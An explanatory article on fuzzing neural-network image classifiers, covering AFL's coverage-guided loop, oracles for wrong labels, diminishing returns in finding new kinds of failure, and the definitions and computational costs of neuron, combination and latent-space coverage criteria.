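# Why fuzzing large neural networks is hard: finding many different failures in limited time

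## How fuzzing works and what changes when the target is a neural network

Fuzzing is an automated way of testing software. A tool called a fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and checks whether the program fails. The name comes from a 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, where Barton Miller's group ran Unix utilities on random input and crashed between a quarter and a third of them. Coverage-guided fuzzers, which came later, record which parts of the program each input reaches and focus on inputs that reach new parts.

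Since 2017, researchers have applied fuzzing to neural networks, mostly image classifiers, where a failure is a wrong answer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) covers 89 papers on the approach. Even the early tools produced thousands of wrong answers, but finding many different failures in the hours available is much harder, partly because of what fuzzing lost when it moved from programs to networks.

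### The loop in American Fuzzy Lop

American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, is the usual model for neural-network fuzzers. Its user supplies a program and at least one ordinary input file. Slightly simplified, the documentation of Google's *american fuzzy lop* repository describes this cycle:

1. AFL loads the starting files into a queue. Each file in the queue is a seed, an input that the fuzzer alters to make new ones.
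2. It takes the next seed and trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.
3. It mutates the seed many times over, for instance by flipping bits, adding small integers, deleting blocks or splicing two files together.
4. It runs the program on each mutated file and records the branches that the program takes.
5. If a mutated file produces a new branch, AFL adds the file to the queue as a further seed. If the program crashes, AFL saves the file in a separate folder.
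6. It returns to the queue for the next seed and carries on until the user stops it.

A fuzzing campaign is one run of a fuzzer on one target, from the first inputs to the stopping point. One pass through AFL's queue can take from a couple of hours to a week.

Step 4 separates AFL from blind fuzzing. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a document on AFL's internals hosted by its successor project, describes the mechanism. When the user compiles the program, AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch point and assigns the point a random number. Whenever execution passes from one point to the next, the inserted code combines the two numbers into an address in a 64-kilobyte table and adds one to the counter there. The table therefore records transitions between branch points as well as the points reached. If one run goes A, B, C, D, E and another goes A, B, C, A, E, AFL treats the second as new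 because it contains the steps from C to A and from A to E. AFL also sorts the counters into coarse bands, so a block that runs twice instead of once counts as new, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not.

This record is the program's coverage, meaning how much of its behaviour the inputs have exercised so far. AFL can check it in microseconds, so using it to guide the search takes very little time.

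Feedback also helps the fuzzer get much further into a program. In a test on GNU patch, a utility that applies edits to files, the starting file exercised 163 transitions. Over a comparable number of executions, blind fuzzing raised that to 265, and AFL with its full feedback raised it to 2,597. In a second test, which started from a valid edit file and allowed only simple mutations, blind fuzzing found no crashes and AFL found one. These results are strong evidence that feedback helps a fuzzer get deeper into the code, at least for this program, but a single crash is weak evidence that getting deeper finds more bugs.

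AFL detects a crash when a fatal signal ends the process, such as the one an operating system sends after an illegal memory access. This check requires no information about what the program is supposed to do.

### The same loop on an image classifier

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. It does this through layers of neurons, each of which computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. One run from pixels to label is called a forward pass. A fuzzer testing a classifier runs a forward pass where it would otherwise execute a program.

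| Part of the loop | AFL on a program | Fuzzer on an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | One run of the compiled program | One forward pass |
| Seed | A small, ordinary input file | An image that the network classifies correctly |
| Mutation | Bit flips, deletions, splices | Blur, brightness, rotation and the like |
| Coverage | Transitions between branch points | Activations of neurons |
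| Failure | The process dies on a fatal signal | A wrong label on an image whose meaning has not changed |

The deep-learning libraries and compilers that run a network are a different fuzzing target from the network itself, and Guo and colleagues also distinguish library testing from model testing.

Code branches are no use as a signal for fuzzing a neural network, because a fuzzer that kept inputs only for reaching new branches would have almost nothing to keep after the first image. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a basic network is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by simple operations on single elements. The underlying code may branch often, but mostly on the size of the matrices, which the architecture fixes in advance. A photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck will often take the same branches and differ only in the numbers. In most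 of the systems tested in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

Pei and colleagues therefore count covered neurons. A neuron is covered once some input pushes its output above a chosen threshold, and an input that covers a new neuron is worth keeping. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explicitly compares a newly activated neuron to a new branch transition in a traditional fuzzer.

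The analogy is looser than it looks in the table. A program either takes a branch or does not, but an activation is a continuous value, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as new. Odena and Goodfellow point out that if every new set of activations counted, almost any input would qualify and the signal would not help guide the search. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) also found too many near-duplicates in *DeepHunter*, so they divided each neuron's range into buckets, an idea they took from AFL's bands. A rule that turns a network's internal values into a score in this way is called a coverage criterion. Researchers have proposed many, which differ widely in their formulas and in how much computation they need.

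The reasoning behind coverage is also weaker for networks than for ordinary code. A faulty line of code cannot cause a crash unless the program executes it, so reaching more lines is a precondition for finding more bugs. For networks, Guo and colleagues describe the link between higher coverage and more errors as an underlying assumption of the field. Pei and colleagues motivate it with a classifier that tells faces from cars and fails only when its neurons for "nose" and "red" are both strongly active. Few ordinary test photographs show a clown's red nose, so random testing would probably miss the fault. But counting neurons one at a time could miss it too, because once one picture has activated "nose" and another "red", a picture that activates both adds no coverage. Experiments are needed to show whether higher coverage finds more failures in a network.

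Mutation also needs a new design. A file parser should handle any file without crashing, so a garbled file is a fair test. But a garbled image has no correct label, so a strange label from the classifier is not a mistake. For a network, then, a mutation is a small change to a seed that should not affect the correct answer. Xie and colleagues found that AFL's bit flips generate too many meaningless images, so they used eight transformations instead. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur, noise) and four move pixels (translation, scaling, shearing, rotation).

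Small changes add up when the fuzzer mutates an already mutated image. Xie and colleagues therefore allow only one mutation that moves pixels in any chain of mutations, and they limit how much the pixel values can change overall. The limit is a compromise, because small mutations rarely cause failures and large ones cause many meaningless failures.

### Deciding that an answer is wrong

When a network labels a 6 as a 5, the forward pass finishes normally and returns a valid label, so the fuzzer gets no signal that the label is wrong. It needs a rule from outside the network, which testers call an oracle, to decide whether an output is wrong.

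A few faults in neural networks can be detected without knowing the correct answer for an input. Odena and Goodfellow searched for inputs that make a network's arithmetic produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined result. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a deliberately poor implementation of its loss function, the formula that scores errors in training. No image in the dataset triggered the fault, but their fuzzer quickly found inputs that did. A simple check on the network's numbers catches this fault, but it can't detect when the network assigns the wrong label, which is the more common concern.

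People use fuzzing partly because labelling images by hand is expensive. Two substitutes for hand-labelling every mutated image are common.

The seed comes from a test set that people have already labelled. If the mutation preserves the seed's meaning, the mutated image keeps the seed's label, and any other answer from the network is wrong. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, which checks a known relation between two outputs when nobody knows what either output should be. *DeepEvolution* (2019) gives the example of a sine function, where a tester may have no independent value for sin(*x*) but knows that sin(π − *x*) must equal it, so a significant difference between the two results exposes a defect. For a classifier, the relation is that an image of a 6 should get the same label after a slight blur.

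This oracle needs only one network and one comparison of labels. It is reliable only if the mutation leaves the correct label unchanged. Rotating an image of a 6 far enough turns it into a 9, and the oracle will then record a failure when the network correctly answers 9.

**Disagreement between models.** The fuzzer runs several networks built for the same task and flags any input on which their answers differ. Pei and colleagues reason that if one self-driving system turns left where the others turn right, one of them is probably wrong. The technique predates its use on neural networks. Google's AFL documentation recommends it for finding bugs that don't cause a crash. For example, a developer can make the target program abort whenever two arithmetic libraries return different results for the same input, so that the fuzzer treats the mismatch as a crash.

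Testing for disagreement between networks is attractive because it needs no labels. However, *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that it cannot identify the network at fault. It also misses mistakes that all the networks share. The method requires several comparable networks, which *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) gives as the reason DeepXplore does not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

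*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes a variant in which TensorFuzz compares a network that uses 32-bit numbers with a 16-bit copy of itself. The copy is meant to make the same decisions as the original, so any disagreement is a defect, regardless of which one classifies the image correctly.

Given an oracle, a "failure" is a mutated input that the network gets wrong although it got the original right. Papers also call this a "corner case", and some keep the word "crash".

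### One digit, one iteration

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) shows a failure whose seed is an image of a 6 from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. The network classifies the seed correctly, so it enters the starting queue along with 24,165 other test images. The queue excludes images that the network misclassifies before fuzzing begins, because those failures are already known.

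The fuzzer picks the 6 from the queue and transforms it with an automatic contrast adjustment, which stretches the range of pixel values so that dark areas become darker and light ones lighter. A person still reads the altered image as a 6. The fuzzer then runs the network on this image and collects the label, which is now 5, and the internal values for the coverage score. The oracle compares the 5 with the inherited label, 6, and finds a mismatch, so the fuzzer files the image as a failure and removes it from the queue.

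If the answer had stayed at 6, the fuzzer would have used coverage to decide whether to keep the image. Suppose it uses the simple criterion that counts neurons above a threshold. The fuzzer compares the neurons this image activated with those that earlier images activated. If at least one is new, the fuzzer adds the altered 6 to the queue as a seed with the same label, and a later iteration may add blur on top of the contrast change. Otherwise, it discards the image. In both cases, it then takes another seed from the queue.

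Graphics processors handle many images at once, so some fuzzers mutate and evaluate whole batches, but the steps happen in much the same order. Vekariya and colleagues stop after 15,000 iterations, or sooner if the queue is empty, whereas Xie and colleagues give each campaign 24 hours.

When the fuzzer keeps a mutant, it adds it to the queue alongside its parent. After a while, one image of a 6 may have dozens of descendants there, and the fuzzer has to choose between them and digits it has never mutated.

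### Three measures of a campaign

A fuzzing campaign is judged by how many failures it finds, how varied they are, and how long it takes. Variety is the hardest of these to measure, though again it is easier for programs than for neural networks. AFL treats a crash as unique only if its execution record contains a transition absent from all earlier crashes, or lacks one that every earlier crash shared. According to AFL++'s documentation, this rule inflates the count early in a campaign, but the inflation soon levels off.

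Researchers cannot sort a network's failures by code branch, because nearly every input takes the same branches. A thousand failures may all be versions of one blurred 6. Pei and colleagues similarly warned that a search that maximises only disagreement between networks may keep finding the same root cause in different forms. Researchers therefore use indirect measures of variety, such as which classes the network confused or how many different seeds led to failures. Seed utilisation is the share of starting seeds from which a campaign produced at least one failure.

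A fast fuzzing campaign can still find little variety. Vekariya and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next seed, including TensorFuzz's, which favours the newest entries in the queue. The choice of rule made no significant difference to running time, and a campaign with the fastest coverage criterion took roughly two hours. But under TensorFuzz's rule, the failures came from an average of only 6.99% of the starting seeds, compared with 77.58% under a rule that limits how often the fuzzer may mutate the descendants of any one seed. More than nine in ten of the labelled images used as seeds therefore yielded no failure, and the tester can't tell whether the network is sound on them or the fuzzer never tried them. Low seed utilisation doesn't prove that the failures are all alike, since one image can lead to several different failures, and Vekariya and colleagues treat the figure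 as a diagnostic rather than a goal.

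## The size of the search space and the falling rate of new failures

No fuzzer can try more than a tiny fraction of the images that a classifier might receive. A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, which allows 256⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for larger classifiers, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, which allows about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ images. A computer that had run a billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10²⁷.

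Nearly all of these images are meaningless static, which a fuzzer avoids by staying near its seeds. But even a single seed has an enormous number of variants near it. A person would barely notice if each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image moved by at most 8 levels up or down. Each value then has 17 options (fewer if it is already close to 0 or 255), which gives up to 17³⁰⁷² variants, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. Xie and colleagues also allow changes of any size if they affect few enough pixels. There are about 10⁴⁶ ways to change ten pixels of a 28 × 28 grey image.

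Fuzzers often apply named transformations such as blur and rotation, which narrows the choice. Suppose each of Xie and colleagues' eight transformations had ten settings. Even under their rule that at most one mutation in a chain may move pixels, a single seed would have about 614 million possible chains of five mutations. Many of those chains would produce nearly the same image, but a campaign of 15,000 iterations, the limit in Vekariya and colleagues' experiments, could try very few of them.

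### What branches do for a fuzzer

The size of the input space alone does not explain why networks are harder to fuzz than programs, because a program that reads files can have just as many possible inputs. A byte, like a grey pixel, has 256 possible values, so there are exactly as many 784-byte files as 28 × 28 grey images.

Michał Zalewski showed how AFL handles this in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it fuzz a JPEG decoder. The decoder rejected the file. Within about a millisecond, AFL tried a version with a different first byte. The decoder rejected that too, but took a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept the version as a seed. AFL soon found a second byte that completed the standard opening of a JPEG file, and it repeated this process for several hundred generations and several hundred million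 executions. After about six hours on eight processor cores, it had produced a valid image, blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

This worked because the fuzzer could find the correct bytes one at a time. Guessing two bytes at once would mean searching 65,536 combinations. If the program behaves differently when only the first byte is correct, the fuzzer can keep that byte and work on the next, which takes at most 256 + 256 = 512 systematic tries. For ten bytes, this method takes at most 2,560 tries, while guessing them all at once would mean searching roughly 10²⁴ combinations.

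Zalewski also gave an example that defeats the method. If a program compares a 14-character password with the correct one in a single operation, a guess with 13 correct characters takes the same branch as a guess with none. The fuzzer therefore has to guess all 14 characters at once, from about 5 × 10³³ combinations.

Branches therefore sort a huge number of inputs into groups that a fuzzer can track. According to AFL++'s documentation, a typical target has between 2,000 and 10,000 discoverable branch points, and AFL's queue usually grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 files.

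A typical image classifier has no such groups. It is a feed-forward network, meaning data passes through the layers once in a fixed order, and the network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image.

Many networks contain a kind of switch, but these switches are much less useful to a fuzzer than branches. A common type of neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, so each image turns some neurons on and leaves others off. A thousand of these neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint settings, about 10³⁰¹, which is far too many to track as whole patterns. Tracking each neuron separately misses combinations such as "nose" with "red". A newly active neuron also doesn't necessarily bring the fuzzer closer to a failure. In the JPEG decoder, passing a branch was progress towards a valid file because a programmer wrote the branches to tell valid headers from invalid ones.

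Networks do offer one kind of guidance that ordinary programs lack. Pei and colleagues point out that most networks compute differentiable functions, so a tester with access to the weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, then adjust all the pixels to make a wrong answer more likely. Their tool used this method to find an average of one failure per second on an ordinary laptop.

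### Why the first failure is cheap

A failure is often close to an image that the network classifies correctly. In one of Pei and colleagues' examples, a self-driving network correctly steers left on a photograph of a road, but steers right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version. They also cite earlier work in which changes too small for a person to see fooled the best classifiers of the time.

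Those examples show that nearby failures exist, but not how common they are. As a rough indication, Vekariya and colleagues recorded 77.58% seed utilisation under one queue rule, meaning that the permitted mutations could reach a failure from most of the starting images. However, those failures may have been more than a few grey levels away, and mutations that did not preserve an image's meaning could have inflated the figure.

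The number of random tests needed to find a first failure depends on the share of inputs that fail, not on the size of the space. If one in a million of the 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants around a seed were failures, random testing would need about a million tests on average to find the first. There would also be about 10³⁷⁷⁴ failures around that seed, most of them near-copies of one another, so a fuzzer could report new failing images indefinitely without finding a new kind of failure.

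### The expected number of kinds

The rate at which new kinds appear follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each test has a fixed probability *p*ᵢ of producing failure kind *i*, regardless of earlier tests. The probability that one test misses this kind is 1 − *p*ᵢ, and the probability that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The probability of having seen it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the kinds gives the expected number seen after *n* tests:

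S(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

The probability of finding a rare kind of failure at first grows almost in proportion to the number of tests, *n*. It reaches about 63% when *n* = 1/*p*ᵢ and then levels off.

A network might have six kinds of failure. The most common appears in one test in 10, the next in one in 100, and so on down to one in a million.

| Tests | Expected failures | Expected kinds |
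|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 11,111 | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 5.6 |

Running ten times as many tests finds ten times as many failures but only about one more kind of failure. About 90% of the failures belong to the most common kind. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind falls from one in nine at the start to about one in 2,100 after 1,000 tests and about one in 21,000 after 10,000.

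This pattern occurs because the probabilities vary widely. If all six kinds of failure had a probability of one in 1,000, a fuzzer would find 3.8 of them on average after 1,000 tests and almost certainly all six after 10,000.

### Böhme and Falk's measurements on software

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined how discovery slows in real software fuzzing campaigns. They used more than four years of processor time on three collections of programs.

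| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each campaign | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, each with a known vulnerability | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours, or 90 days for one program | 10 |

Böhme and Falk then asked how much more a fuzzer would find in the same time with more machines. In most of the LibFuzzer results, each doubling of the machines added a roughly constant number of discoveries. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 98.83% of the variation (R²) in the number of OSS-Fuzz campaigns that ended in a crash, and 98.56% and 97.26% of the variation in the number of known vulnerabilities found in one-minute and eight-minute campaigns. They conclude that finding linearly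 more bugs in a fixed time takes exponentially more machines.

AFL's results were less regular. For three of the six programs it fuzzed, the number of seeds added to the queue fitted the straight line with an R² above 97%, and for the other three the returns fell even faster. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more coverage in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, a library for reading XML files, coverage growth unexpectedly sped up partway through, and the 90-day campaigns showed two straight phases with different slopes. A long flat stretch therefore doesn't prove that a fuzzer has found everything it can.

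Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines in these results by dividing the times recorded in each campaign by the number of machines, as if one fuzzer had run faster. The study is therefore good evidence about how discovery slows over time, but much weaker evidence about real clusters. Their second result, that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, follows directly from this method. Each vulnerability curve is based on fewer than ten extra discoveries, whereas the coverage curves are based on hundreds or thousands.

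Böhme and Falk intended their model of perfect sharing between machines to be optimistic. In a small test of their own, 32 guided fuzzers that did not share a queue scaled little better than 32 blind ones. By contrast, *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports a speed-up greater than the number of machines, even after synchronisation overhead, and suggests that this might cast doubt on the law. A faster parallel fuzzer would shift the curve, but each new bug could still take more computation to find than the last.

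Other work on software also finds diminishing returns. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which code coverage grew roughly logarithmically. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of vulnerability discovery as a power law, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so some vulnerabilities surface only after a very long time. In that model, the rate may fall steeply because vulnerabilities differ widely in how hard they are to find, or because the tester's methods suit only certain types. In the second case, a different method might find more vulnerabilities, while adding machines would help little.

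### Do the assumptions hold for networks?

Under the formula, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure can only fall as the fuzzer finds more kinds, whatever the probabilities. How quickly it falls depends on assumptions that Böhme and Falk checked only against software.

Their logarithmic law holds only if the probabilities roughly follow a power law, with a few very common kinds of failure and many very rare ones. They infer this from the straight lines in their data, and they say the law fails if all kinds are equally likely or only one exists. A classifier's failures could plausibly have a similar spread, since it may confuse a 4 with a 9 far more often than with a 0. But if the most common kind were only 100 times as likely as the rarest, instead of 100,000 times, ten times the work would find many more of the remaining kinds.

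The number of kinds of failure also depends on how the tester defines a kind. A software bug usually has a location in the code, and changing the code there removes the bug. For a neural network, the tester might count each pair of correct and wrong labels as one kind. A network with ten classes then has only 90 kinds, so a long campaign could find them all. A network with 1,000 classes has 999,000.

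Böhme and Falk derive the formula for blind random testing, which fits the assumption of fixed probabilities. In a guided campaign, the probabilities change with the queue. While a fuzzer is mutating a 6, it cannot find a failure on a 2, and if the queue is full of descendants of a few seeds, many kinds of failure are almost unreachable.

In software fuzzing, new bugs become rarer the longer a program is tested, so spreading time over many programs finds bugs faster than concentrating it on one, though it can miss deeper bugs (*Fuzzing at Scale*, 2024). For neural networks, the same reasoning favours spreading tests over many starting images, at least early in a campaign.

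### When guidance is worth its cost

Faster hardware increases the number of tests, *n*. Odena and Goodfellow note that fuzzing speed can in theory scale linearly with hardware if the machines do not have to keep their queues perfectly synchronised. But in the six-kind example, ten times the hardware would add only about one kind.

Guidance can instead raise the probabilities *p*ᵢ. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners to comment on their results, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. But computing feedback takes time, so the fuzzer can run fewer tests in the same period.

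Suppose that guidance makes every kind of failure *k* times as likely per test but makes each test take *c* times as long. Only *n*/*c* tests then fit in the time that *n* took before. The probability of missing a rare kind of failure changes from about e^(−*np*) to about e^(−(*k*/*c*)*np*), so guidance helps only if *k* is greater than *c*.

Yield here has to mean the number of new kinds of failure, because a method can find more kinds while finding fewer failures in total. In the six-kind example, 10,000 unguided tests find about 3.74 kinds and 1,111 failures on average. Suppose a coverage signal doubles the time each test takes, and its only benefit is to make the one-in-100,000 kind ten times as likely. The same amount of time then allows 5,000 tests, which find about 3.79 kinds but only 556 failures. If the signal had no benefit, the expected number of kinds would drop to 3.44.

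AFL easily meets this condition on most programs because recording branches adds little overhead. It also applies a rough version of the rule to individual inputs. According to AFL++'s documentation, AFL's strict time limits reject inputs that might, for example, improve coverage by 1% while running 100 times slower.

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, formalize the trade-off. They divide a program's inputs into groups in which either every input reveals the same error or none does. A random tester may sample the same group many times. An ideal systematic tester never samples a group twice, but takes *c* times as long per test. The goal is to sample groups that together contain a share *x* of all inputs. Random testing is expected to reach it first if *c* exceeds 1/(e*x*(1 − *x*)), where e is about 2.718. For *x* = 90%, the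 limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41. For *x* = 99%, the limit rises to about 370 milliseconds, because random testing spends more of its time on groups it has already sampled.

Real coverage signals have to take less time to compute than this limit suggests, since no neural-network fuzzer can guarantee a new kind of behaviour with every test. Even in Böhme and Paul's own simulations, the systematic tester often had to be significantly faster than the formula requires. It could be much slower and still be worth using when the inputs fell into a few huge groups and many tiny ones. A relatively slow signal could therefore still be worthwhile if a network's failures are spread in that way and the signal leads the fuzzer to the rare ones.

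Which method is more efficient can also change during a campaign. Random testing finds common errors quickly and then slows down, whereas the ideal systematic tester finds errors at a steady rate. Böhme and Paul therefore propose starting with random tests and switching once the systematic method is expected to find more errors per unit of time. In their simulations, this combination did about as well as the better of the two methods, or outperformed both.

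The size of the target matters if the time spent on guidance grows faster than the time needed to run a test. The 2014 conference paper *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* concludes that if analysis time increases with program size, random testing is generally more efficient for programs above a certain size. In a neural network, the forward pass also takes longer as the network grows. Doubling the number of equally sized layers roughly doubles both the forward-pass time and the number of activations, so the time to compute a signal that reads each activation once stays about the same relative to the forward pass. A signal that compares every neuron with every other has about four times as many pairs to process, so its computation time roughly doubles relative to the forward pass.

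## What each coverage signal measures and what it costs to compute

A neural-network fuzzer spends most of each iteration mutating the seed, running the forward pass and calculating coverage. A blind fuzzer needs only the first two steps, so guidance adds the time taken to calculate coverage.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, found that with the code other researchers had released, calculating coverage took over 80% of the testing time. At 80%, a guided test takes five times as long as an unguided one, so guidance is worthwhile only if each guided test is more than five times as likely to reveal a new kind of failure.

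Much of this time was due to slow code. Most of the released programs did their calculations one at a time in loops. Yuan and colleagues rewrote them as matrix operations, which graphics processors carry out in parallel, and this made them over 100 times faster. If that 80% share of the running time shrinks to a hundredth of its size, a guided test takes only about 4% longer than an unguided one.

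### Criteria that treat neurons one at a time

A structural criterion is a coverage criterion computed from individual neurons or combinations of them. The formulas are easiest to follow on a layer of three neurons, A, B and C. Suppose that each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 4 on the training data, and that three test images produce these values:

| Image | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
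| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) added the other four criteria below. In the formulas, *m* is the number of neurons, and a neuron's range is the span of its outputs on the training data.

| Criterion | Formula | After images 1 and 2 | After image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 2 | Neurons that have exceeded the threshold ÷ *m* | 2/3 | 2/3 |
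| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 4 | Sections reached ÷ *km* | 5/12 | 6/12 |
| Boundary coverage | (Neurons that have gone above their range + neurons that have gone below it) ÷ 2*m* | 0/6 | 1/6 |
| Strong-activation coverage | Neurons that have gone above their range ÷ *m* | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage, *k* = 1 | Neurons that have been among the *k* most active in their layer ÷ *m* | 2/3 | 2/3 |

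Image 3 drives A further than any training image did, but it does not change neuron coverage because A and B had already exceeded the threshold and C never does.

For *k*-multisection coverage, the tester divides each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and counts how many the tests have reached. With *k* = 4, each section in the example is one unit wide. Image 3 adds one section because no earlier image gave B a value between 2 and 3. Its value for A, 5.5, adds nothing because it is outside the range.

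Boundary coverage counts only values outside the range, and strong-activation coverage counts only values above it. Ordinary images rarely raise either. When Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through the VGG-19 network, the photographs reached 32.2% of the sections with *k* = 1,000 but only 2.8% of the boundary regions.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a neuron is a poor counterpart to a line of code because a neuron below the threshold can still influence the output, while a line that does not run has no effect. Neurons in the same layer also tend to vary together, which a criterion that records each neuron separately can miss. It can give the same score to a set of tests in which neurons A and B rise together and a set in which A rises as B falls.

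### Criteria for combinations of neurons

One remedy is to count combinations. *Themis* (2024) credits DeepCT with this idea and DeepPath with the related idea of counting paths.

Combination coverage treats each neuron as either on or off. For every group of *t* neurons in a layer, the tester counts how many of the 2ᵗ possible on/off states have occurred. The three-neuron layer has three pairs with four states each, so 12 in all. With a threshold of 2, images 1 and 2 produce six of them. Image 3 adds a seventh because it turns A and B on at the same time. Neuron coverage misses this case, as in Pei and colleagues' example of the "nose" and "red" neurons.

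Path coverage applies the same count to chains that take one neuron from each of several consecutive layers. Three layers of three neurons contain 27 such chains with eight possible states each, or 216 states in total.

Sign-sign coverage, from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), concerns how one neuron influences another in the next layer. To cover a pair, the tester needs two inputs that give both neurons different signs but leave the sign of every other neuron in the first neuron's layer unchanged. This is stricter than neuron coverage and requires more tests. Xie and colleagues considered a criterion of this type for DeepHunter but left it out because it took too much computation on large batches.

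Causality-aware coverage also measures links between layers. The tester runs statistical independence tests on the recorded activations and calculates the share of the network's connections that the results reveal. Researchers usually limit it to a few layers.

Yuan and colleagues' own criterion, NLC (short for neural coverage), drops the on/off states altogether. It uses the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer, which measures how far their outputs vary together:

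cov(*a*, *b*) = average of (*a* − mean of *a*) × (*b* − mean of *b*)

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its output spreads. For a layer of *n* neurons, NLC averages the absolute values of all *n*² covariances. The network's score is the sum of these averages over its layers.

After images 1 and 2, A and B each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −1. The matrix contains that covariance twice, and every entry for C is 0, so the score is 4/9, or 0.44. Image 3 raises it to 0.52.

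NLC can also fall. When a test with outputs *x* joins *N* earlier tests with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the new matrix is

*N*/(*N* + 1) × Σ + *N*/(*N* + 1)² × (*x* − μ)(*x* − μ)ᵀ

The first term shrinks the old covariances, and the second adds the new test's deviation from the mean. A single neuron's variance falls when its new value is within roughly one standard deviation of the mean. If a fourth image produced the mean values of the first three, the score in the example would drop from 0.52 to 0.39.

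Yuan and colleagues deal with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. Suppose one neuron outputs 0, 10 and 5 in turn. The variance after the first two values is 25. The 5 would reduce it to 16.7, so the fuzzer discards that test and the score stays at 25. If the same values arrive in the order 0, 5, 10, the fuzzer keeps all three and the score ends at 16.7.

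*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) criticises NLC for both properties, since adding a test should never reduce coverage and the order of the tests should not matter. A fuzzer that uses NLC can also discard new behaviour that lies between two extremes, such as the 5 in this example, which was unlike either earlier value.

### Criteria based on distance from the training data

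A classifier's later layers condense an image into a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector. A latent-space criterion uses the latent vector from one layer and usually measures its distance from the training images' vectors. Vekariya and colleagues used the vector from the final layer, which has one number per class. For CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, that vector has 100 numbers, whereas a VGG-16 network of the kind they tested has over 12,000 neurons.

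They used four such criteria. In the formulas, *v* is the latent vector of the test image, and μ is the average vector, or centre, of a class in the training data.

| Criterion | Score for one image |
|---|---|
| Likelihood surprise | −log *f*(*v*), where *f* is the estimated density of training vectors around *v* |
| Distance surprise | Distance from *v* to *a* ÷ distance from *a* to *b* |
| Mahalanobis surprise | (*v* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*v* − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predicted class |
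| Latent space class dispersion | Distance from *v* to μ |

The likelihood score estimates the density at *v* by placing a small bell curve on every training vector and averaging the curves' heights at *v*. When few training vectors lie near *v*, the density is low and the score is high.

In the distance score, *a* is the nearest training vector in the class the network predicted, and *b* is the training vector nearest to *a* from any other class. Suppose the latent vector comes from the three-neuron layer. If *a* is 2 units from image 3 and *b* is 2.5 units from *a*, the score is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. A higher score suggests that the image is closer to the boundary between classes.

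The Mahalanobis score adjusts each distance for how much the class normally varies in that direction. Suppose a class has its centre at (2.5, 2.5, 0.5), neurons A and B have standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, and all the neurons vary independently. Image 3 differs from the centre by 3 units in A, so its score is 3²/1.5² = 4. Another image differs by 1.5 units in B and scores 1.5²/0.5² = 9. Latent space class dispersion ranks image 3 higher because it uses the plain distances of 3 and 1.5.

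For a whole test set, the three surprise criteria divide the range of scores into *k* buckets and measure the share of buckets the tests reach. Latent space class dispersion instead averages the distances within each class and then across classes, so adding an image near its class centre can lower the overall average.

During fuzzing, Vekariya and colleagues kept a mutated image if it scored higher than its parent seed. For dispersion, the fuzzer measures the distance from the centre of the correct class.

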